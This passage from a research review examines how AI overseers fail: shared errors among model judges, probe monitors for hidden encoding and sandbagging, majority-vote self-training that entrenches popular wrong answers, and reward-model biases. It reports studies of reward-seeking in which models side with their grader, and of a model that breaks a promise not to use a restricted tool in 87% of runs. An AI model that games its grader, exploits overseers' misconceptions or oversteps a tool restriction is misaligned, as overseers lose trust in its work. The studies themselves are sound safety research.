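This largely reconciles Liu's result with the poor performance of panels of judges. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, but a judge that accepts or rejects an answer can be wrong in only one way. For such a verdict $s = 1$, and the panel in the example would be unanimously wrong 19% of the time. Developers can therefore get more from several models by having each one solve the problem and comparing the solutions than by having each one judge an answer, as long as the solutions are easy to compare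 and the possible mistakes are varied.

A popular wrong answer removes that advantage, because it raises $s$. Liu found two likely examples among the unanimous mistakes on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one, every model gave a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit, and in the other, every model linked an absorption line to its most common source in astronomy. In a rare domain, it may also be that only one of the four models gives the right answer. Two others that share a mistake will then outvote it, unless the voting method gives extra weight to minority answers.

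Liu measured a floor of zero on AIME, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on the broad exam MMLU-Pro, and concludes that models share more misconceptions in science than in mathematics. The evidence for this is thin because the GPQA figure represents 6 of 198 questions, and the floor on OlympiadBench, which Liu classes as mathematics, was higher, at 4.0%. Liu attributes the high MMLU-Pro figure to the exam's ten answer options, arguing that they force wrong answers to coincide, but more options should make models less likely to pick the same wrong answer by chance.

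The panel also scored 36.9% on GPQA and 45.8% on MMLU-Pro, far below what models of this class normally score. A problem with the setup, such as cut-off answers, may therefore have affected both floors.

### Monitors that read internal activity

A monitor that either flags something or doesn't has the same limitation as an accept-or-reject judge, since two monitors that miss the same problem necessarily give the same wrong answer. Some monitors read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, instead of its written verdict. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labeled examples. A model might represent the truth internally even when it writes something else, so probes could conceivably avoid mistakes that written verdicts share.

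Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models and five datasets of true and false claims. If two overseers accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $r$, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two overseers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept 8.8% of false claims. Independent errors would produce an overlap of 4%, and the correlation adds 4.8 percentage points.

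The team adjusted the written verdicts so that they accepted as many claims as the probes did. Pairs of written verdicts then both accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for pairs of probes. Nearly all of this difference came from the overlap expected if errors were independent, which was 9.3% for verdicts and 5.4% for probes. The overlap beyond that was similar, at 4.0% for verdicts and 3.7% for probes. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were no more independent (the correlation was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for verdicts).

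Using models from different families didn't help much either. With one type of probe, it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but shared false acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, shared false acceptance was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Each overseer's error rate mattered about as much as the correlation, so replacing an overseer with a less accurate one from another family can cancel the benefit.

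On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, shared false acceptance fell from 21.0% with written verdicts to 10.2% with probes. This suggests that models sometimes encode that a popular belief is false even when they judge it true in writing. However, the probes were trained on labeled TruthfulQA claims and may have learned features peculiar to the benchmark. The models that wrote the verdicts had no such training and no chance to reason first. Labeled claims are also hard to obtain in a rare domain.

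Gorbett and colleagues also looked for a way to detect shared mistakes without labels. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" with "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Depending on the dataset, this check caught 30–78% of the false claims that two written verdicts shared and 5–77% of those that two probes shared.

The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A firmly held popular misconception would probably produce this pattern. The paper mentions that familiar wording might explain some shared mistakes, but it doesn't test this.

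A probe trained on a judge's labels can also learn the judge's mistakes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a monitor trained on labels from a language-model judge. If the judge labels legitimate but unusual security work as an attack, the monitor can learn to do the same. An evaluation that uses the same judge's labels would then count the false alarm as correct.

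### False alarms on unfamiliar work

How often monitors flag harmless work varies greatly with their design. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect AI agents that hide information by encoding it. The probe raised no false alarms on 1,489 harmless responses from four models. It also raised none on 46 harmless tasks that involved encoding, such as explaining the Base64 format, though that test covered only one model. Without a step that rescales the activations, the false alarm rate was 83–97% on ordinary questions, programming tasks and math problems.

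A monitor can also fail by flagging anything new. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026), a probe for deliberate underperformance flagged about 99% of examples from models that had only received harmless extra training. Including harmless models in the probe's training didn't reliably fix this, and false alarms still reached 89.5% on a harmless type left out of that training. This is the closest evidence on legitimate but unfamiliar work, although the unfamiliar part was how the models had been trained, not the subject they were working on.

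## Training a model on a popular wrong answer

If an overseer accepts a popular wrong answer during training, the model can learn to repeat it, whereas the same mistake on a benchmark produces only one misleading score. In each round, the model samples several answers to a question, the overseer scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. The next round starts from the updated model, which gives those answers more often.

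### How quickly an error grows

Suppose a model gives a popular wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and various other wrong answers the remaining 20%. A simple description of training multiplies the probability $p(a)$ of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward $r(a)$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{\eta r(a)}}{\sum_b p(b)\,e^{\eta r(b)}}.$$

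The number $\eta$ sets the size of each step. If $\eta = 0.5$ and only the popular wrong answer earns a reward of 1, that answer has a factor of about 1.65 and the others have a factor of 1. In the first round, its weight becomes 0.45 × 1.65 = 0.7425 out of a total of 1.2925, so its share rises to 57%. After two rounds, the popular wrong answer has a 69% share and the right answer has 20%. After five rounds, they have 91% and 6%.

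Other grading errors do less damage. The table gives each answer's share after two rounds with three graders. When a grader accepts an answer only some of the time, the table uses the average factor, such as 1 + 0.65 × 0.9 = 1.585 for a 90% acceptance rate.

| Grader | Popular wrong answer (%) | Right answer (%) | Other wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 35.0 | 20.0 |
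| Accepts only the popular wrong answer | 69.0 | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| Accepts the popular wrong answer and the right one | 51.5 | 40.1 | 8.4 |
| Accepts 90% of right and 30% of wrong answers, at random | 35.6 | 48.6 | 15.8 |

A grader that accepts both the right answer and the popular wrong one leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If the grader errs at random, the right answer overtakes the popular one in the first round. The right answer disappears only if the grader consistently prefers the popular one.

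Real training is messier, because all questions share the same model weights and an update on one question can change the answers to others.

### Training on the majority answer

The clearest real case is test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on questions without known answers and its own majority answer serves as the correct one. The usual procedure is:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
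2. The program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training on 32 of the solutions raises the probability of those with a reward.
5. The changed model writes new solutions, and the vote starts again.

Training a model on majority-vote answers often works well. *TTRL* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that a trained model can become more accurate than the majority vote it learned from, and that the method works nearly as well as training on the true answers.

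Training on the majority answer fails when that answer is wrong. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) call this "false-popular mode collapse" in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the share of questions where the majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty across three mathematics benchmarks, from MATH-500 (the easiest) through AMC to AIME 2024.

Accuracy after training gives a rough idea of how often the majority answer is wrong. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, rose from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500. Its final accuracy was 95% on the easiest of the benchmark's five levels, 85% on the middle one and 47% on the hardest. If training mostly makes a model repeat its majority answer, the majority answer after training was wrong on about 5% of the easiest problems and 53% of the hardest.

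Majority training slightly lowered a different small model's accuracy, from 52.1% to 48.6%, on logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. Checking solutions with a logic solver during training raised accuracy to 78.5%.

Some of the reported gains probably don't come from better reasoning. Qwen-3-4B rose from 0.0% to 36.4% on AIME 2024, but voting among a model's answers can't select a right answer if the model never gives one. The model's early solutions may have exceeded the 2,560-token limit, in which case part of what it learned was to finish within that limit.

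### How right answers disappear

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models already solved 44.5% of problems reliably. They newly learned only 0.7% and got worse on 21.6%. The results on MATH-500 vary greatly by model:

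| Model | Problems that got worse (%) | Problems newly learned (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8 | 0.2 | 43.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8 | 0.6 | 77.2 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 52.9 | 89.1 |

Average accuracy rose for all three models because training made them more consistent on problems where the majority answer was already right. Qwen3-4B lost almost nothing because it already reliably answered 74.4% of the problems correctly before training. Llama was harmed much more, although this wasn't visible in its average accuracy.

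Lin and colleagues say Llama went from correct to incorrect on the problems where it got worse, but it must have declined only partly on some of them. Even if Llama always solved the other 46.2% of problems, it would have to solve the declining ones at least 11% of the time to score 52.1%.

For problems that ended with a wrong answer, the team also tracked how often the right answer won the vote. With Llama on MATH-500, it won about 58% of the time at first and almost never in the last third of training. The final figure is low partly because these problems were selected for ending with a wrong answer. The high starting figure is more surprising, because in the simple arithmetic above, the leading answer's share keeps growing. An unlucky vote on a close question could reverse the lead, and so could training on wrong majority answers to other problems. Lin and colleagues suggest that training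 pressure from hard problems reduces performance on easier ones.

The researchers call the early period, when the right answer still has a chance, the "extinction window". The flip rate, which is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, gives some warning that this window is closing. It rose early and then collapsed before accuracy fell. Right answers made up 41.1% of Llama's samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it collapsed. Developers can compute the flip rate without knowing the right answers, but it also falls when a model settles on a right answer.

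### More samples don't correct a wrong majority

A vote can be wrong for two reasons. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or the model may favor the right answer but produce an unrepresentative sample. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these errors mathematically for questions with two possible answers. If each sample is right with probability $\rho$, the chance $V$ that a vote of $m$ samples disagrees with the model's true majority satisfies

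$$V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

If the model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 101 samples picks the wrong answer at most 13% of the time, and a vote over 301 samples at most 0.2%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the 101-sample vote is wrong at least 87% of the time, and the 301-sample vote at least 99.8%. More samples reduce the noise, but when the model's most likely answer is wrong, they make the vote more likely to pick it.

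In the 45–35 example at the start of this section, the answer the model is most likely to give is wrong. The right answer would still win the first vote by chance about one time in six with 64 samples, but only about 0.2% of the time with 640. After two rounds of rewarding the popular answer, the right answer would practically never win even with 64 samples, which may be why the extinction window closes so quickly.

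Wang and colleagues point out that a model's own votes generally can't reveal when the answer it would give most often over many samples is wrong. Their training method makes smaller updates when the vote is close, which addresses only sampling noise. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, but agreement may be strongest on a popular wrong answer.

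The study by Wang and colleagues includes GPQA, a graduate-level science exam that is closer to a rare domain than school mathematics is. The table gives accuracy before and after standard majority training.

| Model | GPQA before (%) | GPQA after (%) | MMLU-Pro mathematics before (%) | MMLU-Pro mathematics after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.1 | 23.5 | 39.5 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.6 | 28.8 | 53.6 | 46.0 |
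| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 36.9 | 72.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.8 | 28.4 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.4 | 27.9 | 43.5 | Training collapsed |

On GPQA, accuracy changed by less than 3 points for every model. But majority training pushes a model toward always giving the same answer to a question, so a right answer that it used to give occasionally may disappear, even if average accuracy barely changes. Sampling the model again would then no longer find that answer. The study doesn't report whether this happened on GPQA.

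The smallest model's drop to 10.9% on MMLU-Pro seems more likely to have come from a general breakdown in training than from separate false majorities. Most of these questions have ten options, so that score is about what guessing would give. Separate false majorities wouldn't normally lower it that far, because the model should still have improved on questions where its majority answer was right.

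These experiments all used small models, and "popular" here means only most common among one model's own answers. They show that training a model on a popular error can reinforce it, but not how often these errors are also common among people.

### What reward models learn from raters

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has chosen the better one. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 depends on the difference between their scores:

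$$P(R_1 \succ R_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. If 60% of raters choose one response, the best-fitting difference between the two responses' scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.

Suppose a fifth of the raters are experts who always choose the right answer over a popular wrong one. If the other raters guess, the right answer wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. If the others instead choose the popular wrong answer 75% of the time, that answer wins 60% of the comparisons and scores 0.41 higher. Non-experts can therefore outvote the experts if they share a misconception, but not if they guess. The reward model would also learn to prefer the wrong answer if the comparisons were judged by a language model that favors popular answers.

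In a rare domain, the reward model may have no training pairs on the question, so it has to generalize from other subjects. It may give similar scores to all the answers it can't assess, without favoring any of them. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) explores this idea by relating a reward model's predictions on unfamiliar questions to the rewards attached to unfamiliar examples in its training. The reward model may instead rely on general features that raters tended to like.

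There is some evidence that raters favor familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this preference is systematic, and that training on annotators' choices makes a model's output less varied. Their argument concerns the text of a response, so it doesn't establish that raters prefer popular claims when the wording is equally familiar.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that training after pretraining makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges. If this holds generally, a model that grades its own training, like DeepSeek-V4, might not become much more biased toward familiar wording with each round of training.

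### Vague answers and technical language

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models share people's preferences about style. They used a language model to rewrite responses, strengthening one feature, such as technical jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people then compared the two versions in each of 100 pairs per feature.

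Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs. They chose the jargon-heavy and vague versions much more often than people did.

In the reward models' training data, when only one response in a pair contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. The jargon result therefore doesn't fit a simple explanation in which non-expert raters train reward models to prefer everyday language. The models may have exaggerated the raters' slight preference for jargon. But raters favored list formatting more strongly, at 65.5%, and the models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the test pairs for that feature. So an imbalance in the training data doesn't by itself predict where a reward model will differ from human judgment.

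A preference for jargon could help a correct specialist answer, but it could equally help a wrong answer written in technical language. A preference for vagueness is more likely to hurt specialist answers, which often depend on a precise claim. Of the 100 questions in the vagueness test, 78 were human-written and about language-processing research, so the result extends to one specialized field. However, the answers in each pair differed in style, and the pairs weren't designed to compare a true answer with a popular false one.

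### Do reward models favor popular claims?

Several studies come close to testing this, but none separates popularity from ignorance.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" More frequent words got higher scores, even after the team controlled for how positive the words were. This is direct evidence that the models favor common words, but the question has no correct answer. On a factual question, a reward model that has learned the right answer might still score that answer highest.

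On the factual questions in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, the reward models were worse at rejecting errors that language models had made naturally than errors they had been instructed to make. This may be because the natural errors include popular misconceptions, or because the deliberate errors were clumsier. The benchmark is also a poor test of conflict cases because of how it was built. GPT-4o labeled the responses as accurate or inaccurate, and the team discarded about 30% of the cases because Claude Sonnet 3.7 disagreed about which response was most accurate. If both models shared a misconception, the benchmark would count it as correct, and if only one had it, the case would probably be discarded.

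*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) uses common misconceptions more directly. It takes about 75 from TruthfulQA and 50 from a podcast, adds more generated by GPT-4, and groups them by difficulty. But sycophancy means agreeing with the user, so a reward model that favors a misconception in such a test may be favoring agreement. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language-model judges chose the more flattering response about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

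The best evidence against a bias toward popular answers comes from mathematics. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) had language models write many solutions to each problem and looked at which wrong solution a reward model scored highest. For most problems, that solution's answer appeared fewer than five times among the samples, and frequent wrong answers seldom scored highest. The researchers think reward models have trouble with unusual responses because their training data contained few of them.

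This result is weaker than it looks, because rare wrong answers can make up most of the wrong solutions. Suppose six of 20 wrong solutions give the same answer and the other 14 each give a different one. A reward model that scored them at random would rank a rare answer highest 70% of the time. To show a preference for rare errors, the study would need to compare its results with this kind of baseline.

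Li and colleagues also found that choosing the highest-scored solution worked better than majority voting on hard problems but worse on easy ones. A reward model that strongly favored the popular answer would make nearly the same choices as a vote, so this too is evidence against a strong bias. But a reward model doesn't have to be particularly good to beat voting on the hardest problems, because the solver got those right at most once in ten attempts, and a majority vote will usually fail on them.

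The matched test described in the first section would work here too. A reward model that couldn't identify the correct answer but had no bias toward popular answers would give about the same score to a popular wrong answer and an equally plausible obscure one.

### Learning what the grader accepts

Training could also teach a model to predict which answers its grader will accept, and to give those. If the grader is competent, this model behaves the same on ordinary cases as one that gives right answers. The two differ on conflict cases where the grader believes the popular wrong answer. There, the model that predicts its grader would give the popular answer even if it knew the right one, and might still give the right one when it thought no one was grading.

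Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied the broader tendency behind this. In this joint project, the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI define reward-seeking as basing behavior on beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that graders reward a coding style $f$ while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is

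$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other party and the rate is how often the model uses style $f$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Giving the other party the opposite preference matters, because a model told only about the grader might reasonably assume that users want the same thing.

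The team applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding tests. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so training hadn't simply made the model more responsive to any authority.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) includes a test in which the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a task. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time after reading documents in which the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke its promise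 at a rate near 87% before reading any documents, so most of the effect came from telling it that the grader rewarded honesty.

The study used short coding tasks and one training run, and most of its measurements concerned neutral choices such as single or double quotation marks. It didn't test factual questions or popular wrong answers, and the experimenters told the model what the grader preferred. To exploit a grader's misconceptions, a model would have to work out which false claims the grader accepts for each question. That might be easy when the grader is a similar model, since the model's own first guess would often match the answer the grader accepts.

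Researchers could adapt the method to conflict cases by training one copy of a model on documents that describe graders as accepting the popular answer and users as wanting the specialist one, and another copy on documents that describe the reverse. They would have to check that the documents hadn't changed the model's beliefs about the subject itself, for example by asking the same questions in a setting with no sign of a grader.

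## How AI judges compare with experts in specialised fields

Experts can often recognize a rare correct answer that most people and most models would miss, so researchers use expert verdicts to check AI judges. But experts sometimes disagree, so a judge's rate of agreement with them is hard to interpret without knowing how often they agree with one another. For example, 70% agreement with physicians is poor if physicians agree with each other 95% of the time, but good if they agree only 65% of the time.

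### Agreement with experts and among experts

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of AI and expert judges in dietetics and mental health. GPT-4 and ten experts in each field chose the better of two answers to each of 25 questions.

Three studies used newer judges. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with physicians who had graded answers to clinical cases. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer each of 3,800 questions from flashcards for German medical students. In law, *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) had three reviewers grade each of 45 solutions to exam-style German cases without knowing who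 or what had written them.

| Field | Items | Experts | Judge | Judge's agreement with experts | Experts' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | 25 pairs | 10 dietitians | GPT-4 | 64% | 75% |
| Mental health | 25 pairs | 10 psychologists | GPT-4 | 60% | 72% |
| German clinical questions | 19,000 answers | 10 physicians | Gemini 3 Flash | κ = 0.69 | κ = 0.71 |
| German law, human-written | 30 solutions | 5 reviewers | GPT-5.4-mini | r = 0.76 | 0.71 (unaided), 0.46 (AI-assisted) |
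| German law, machine-written | 15 solutions | 5 reviewers | GPT-5.4-mini | r = 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Emergency cases | Part of a set of 9,217 scores | 11 physicians for the whole set | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% |
| NEJM Healer teaching cases | Same set | Same group | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 77% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | Same set | Same group | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% |
| NEJM case conferences | Same set | Same group | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
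| Patient management cases | Same set | Same group | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% |

In the law rows, the judge's figure is its correlation with the average of three reviewers' grades, and the experts' figure is the reliability of a single reviewer's grade.

GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians and psychologists less often than they agreed with one another, but the evidence is weak because it comes from so few questions. GPT-4's agreement rates on overall preference are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that the team compared its choice on each of the 25 questions with the experts' joint verdict. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement to 68% with the dietitians and 64% with the psychologists, which would be one more question in each field. When the survey asked which answer was more accurate, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 56% of the time and with the psychologists 80% of the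 time, which is consistent with 5 of 9 questions and 8 of 10.

If GPT-4's figures do use a joint verdict, the table's comparison favors GPT-4, because an individual usually agrees with a group's majority more often than with another individual. The German physicians' average agreement was 0.61 in pairs but 0.71 when Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the others' consensus. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of their nine judges, nearly reached 0.71. However, the flashcards cover standard exam material, so the result may not extend to rare subjects.

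The table also makes the results from Buckley and colleagues look better than they would be in practice, because each row shows the best of three commercial models on that task. No single model matched the physicians on all five tasks. On the landmark diagnostic cases, scored on a 19-point scale, Gemini agreed with the physicians on 68% of answers, while Claude and GPT-5 agreed on only 28–30%. A hospital that chose Claude for its results on emergency cases would have had a poor judge for the landmark cases.

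Agreement between AI judges and experts depends heavily on how much interpretation the task requires. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as extracting information from records, but 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning such as diagnosis. Physicians agreed with one another only slightly better on complex reasoning, at 0.57 to 0.73. Detailed grading criteria seem to help. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict as trained annotators on 95% of 3,864 specific criteria.

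How agreement with experts is measured can matter as much as which judge is used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

Evidence from chemistry is more limited. For *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists and an AI judge rated the quality of 600 benchmark questions, and the judge agreed with the chemists about as well as they agreed with one another. But the questions had already passed an AI screening, and the ratings were nearly all high, which makes agreement easy. The judge also rated questions and did not check whether answers were correct.

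### German law and machine-written solutions

Nagl and colleagues used 15 cases, each with one solution from a person working alone, one from a person using AI and one from a model. GPT-5.4-mini graded all the solutions on a 100-point scale, using a reference solution and the same criteria as the reviewers.

On the human-written solutions, including those written with AI help, the judge's grade differed from the reviewers' mean by an average of 10.8 points. The reviewers' highest and lowest grades for a solution were an average of 23.9 points apart. If their grades are roughly normally distributed, a fourth reviewer's grade would typically differ from the mean of the other three by about 13 points, so the judge's grade was at least as close to their mean as another reviewer's would have been.

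The judge did worse on the machine-written solutions. Its average distance from the reviewers' mean rose to 13.1 points, and its agreement with them on whether a solution should pass fell from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.40. Its correlation with the reviewers on whether the legal result was correct also fell, from 0.76 to 0.62. The reviewers agreed with each other about as well on the machine-written solutions as on those by unaided people, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the judge's worse results. But there were only 15 machine-written solutions, so chance could explain much of the difference.

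Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer. For each reviewer, they checked whether the judge or that reviewer came closer to the other reviewers' grades. The judge came at least as close 62% of the time on human-written solutions and 41% of the time on machine-written ones. By the test's formal standard, it could replace three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions and none on machine-written ones. The result for machine-written solutions is partly due to the smaller sample, since passing the test takes more evidence than failing it.

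Most AI overseers grade machine-written answers, so the lower figures are the more relevant ones.

### Leniency, polish and missed faults

Favoring popular answers is only one reason an AI judge can disagree with experts. It can also be lenient toward all work, reward polished writing or miss technical faults.

The clearest case of leniency comes from programming education. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged the feedback. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Each item has only one human label, so labeling mistakes could affect these rates, and they can't be compared with how often experts agree with each other.

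The experts marked only 453 of 5,973 feedback items (7.6%) as invalid, so a judge can look accurate without being useful. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones is right 90.6% of the time, while one that accepts everything is right 92.4% of the time. Of the items the first judge accepts, 6.0% are still invalid, only slightly below the 7.6% among all items.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. Its higher catch rate may partly reflect a tendency to reject more feedback of both kinds rather than a better ability to tell them apart. About a fifth of the invalid items referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Accepting one of those shows a failure to check the feedback against the program rather than a preference for a common belief.

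*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports an even more extreme result. Three models took the procurement-law examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The official committee and GPT-4o both graded the models' written judgments, with GPT-4o using the committee's criteria and a correct legal analysis.

| Author of the judgment | Total, committee (of 100) | Total, GPT-4o | Legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o | Language, committee (of 10) | Language, GPT-4o |
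|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 |

All three judgments fell short of the 50 points needed to pass. The committee found that they cited irrelevant or nonexistent provisions, and that GPT-4.1 had raised a legal problem that wasn't in the case. GPT-4o missed these technical faults despite having the correct analysis. In the finance questions described earlier, by contrast, a correct reference answer corrected most of GPT-4o's grading errors.

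Fluent writing may explain some of the inflated scores. The committee said that GPT-4.1's text looked like a genuine ruling at first glance, even to its own members. But Bielik's text was hard to follow and earned only 3 of 10 points for language, and GPT-4o still gave it 85 points overall. General leniency would better explain that score. The study covers only three judgments on a single case. The committee also gave one joint set of scores, so we can't tell how much individual examiners would have differed.

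The judges in the German law study are newer and, at least on average, much less lenient. The table shows how far each judge's average grade was above or below the reviewers' average.

| Judge | Human-written solutions (points) | Machine-written solutions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 |
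| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +8.7 | +16.7 |

Five of the six judges were more lenient toward machine-written solutions, by 3 to 11 points. Uniform leniency would raise both columns equally, so this difference suggests that the judges reward polish or share the preference for model-written text discussed earlier. Only Gemini and Qwen were clearly more lenient than the reviewers on the machine-written solutions; the other judges' differences could be due to chance.

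Current judges can also be too strict. On difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (the NEJM case conferences in the first table), physicians in the study by Buckley and colleagues gave an average score of 88%, while GPT-5 gave 80%, Gemini 77% and Claude 71%. If the physicians were right, the judges undervalued good answers to hard cases. A judge biased against rare diagnoses would do the same. But the physicians may have been too generous, as Buckley and colleagues note, and the scores don't show whether the undervalued diagnoses were the rare ones.

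Whether an AI judge counts as lenient can depend on which expert it is compared with. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), one clinician approved 52% of 50 answers and another approved 70%. The four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%, so all four were more lenient than the first clinician, but at least one was stricter than the second.

AI judges also rarely decline to judge an answer. The German physicians declined more often as questions got harder, but seven of the nine AI judges declined at most 0.51% of the time, and two of the strongest gave a verdict on every answer. A judge that always gives a verdict may favor the popular answer when it lacks the knowledge to judge, but Philipp and colleagues didn't test for this.

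### How high agreement can hide failure on conflict cases

Close agreement with experts, like high average accuracy, can hide an AI judge's failure on every conflict case. Suppose experts have labeled 100 answers as right or wrong, 90 from ordinary cases and 10 from conflict cases. A judge that matches the experts on every ordinary case but on none of the conflict cases still agrees with them on 90% of the answers.

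| Judge | Correct verdicts on ordinary cases (of 90) | Correct verdicts on conflict cases (of 10) | Agreement with the labels | Correlation with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge that fails every conflict case | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0.80 |
| AI judge that errs at random on a tenth of answers | 81 | 9 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Human expert who errs at random on a fifth of answers | 72 | 8 | 80% | 0.60 |

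Even the first judge agrees with the labels better than the human expert does. With this balance of right and wrong answers, a judge that errs on a share $c$ of all answers, equally often in both directions, has a correlation of

$$r = 1 - 2c.$$

If 3% of the answers come from conflict cases, a judge that gets all of those wrong and the rest right still has a correlation of 0.94.

Researchers often accept much lower correlations as evidence that a judge works. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), a medical judge's scores correlated with physicians' scores at 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the criterion. In *AppellateGen* (2026), which covers appeal judgments, the correlations with four legal experts on 50 cases ranged from 0.45 to 0.77. Both judges may be useful for comparing models, but with correlations at these levels, they could still fail on many conflict cases.

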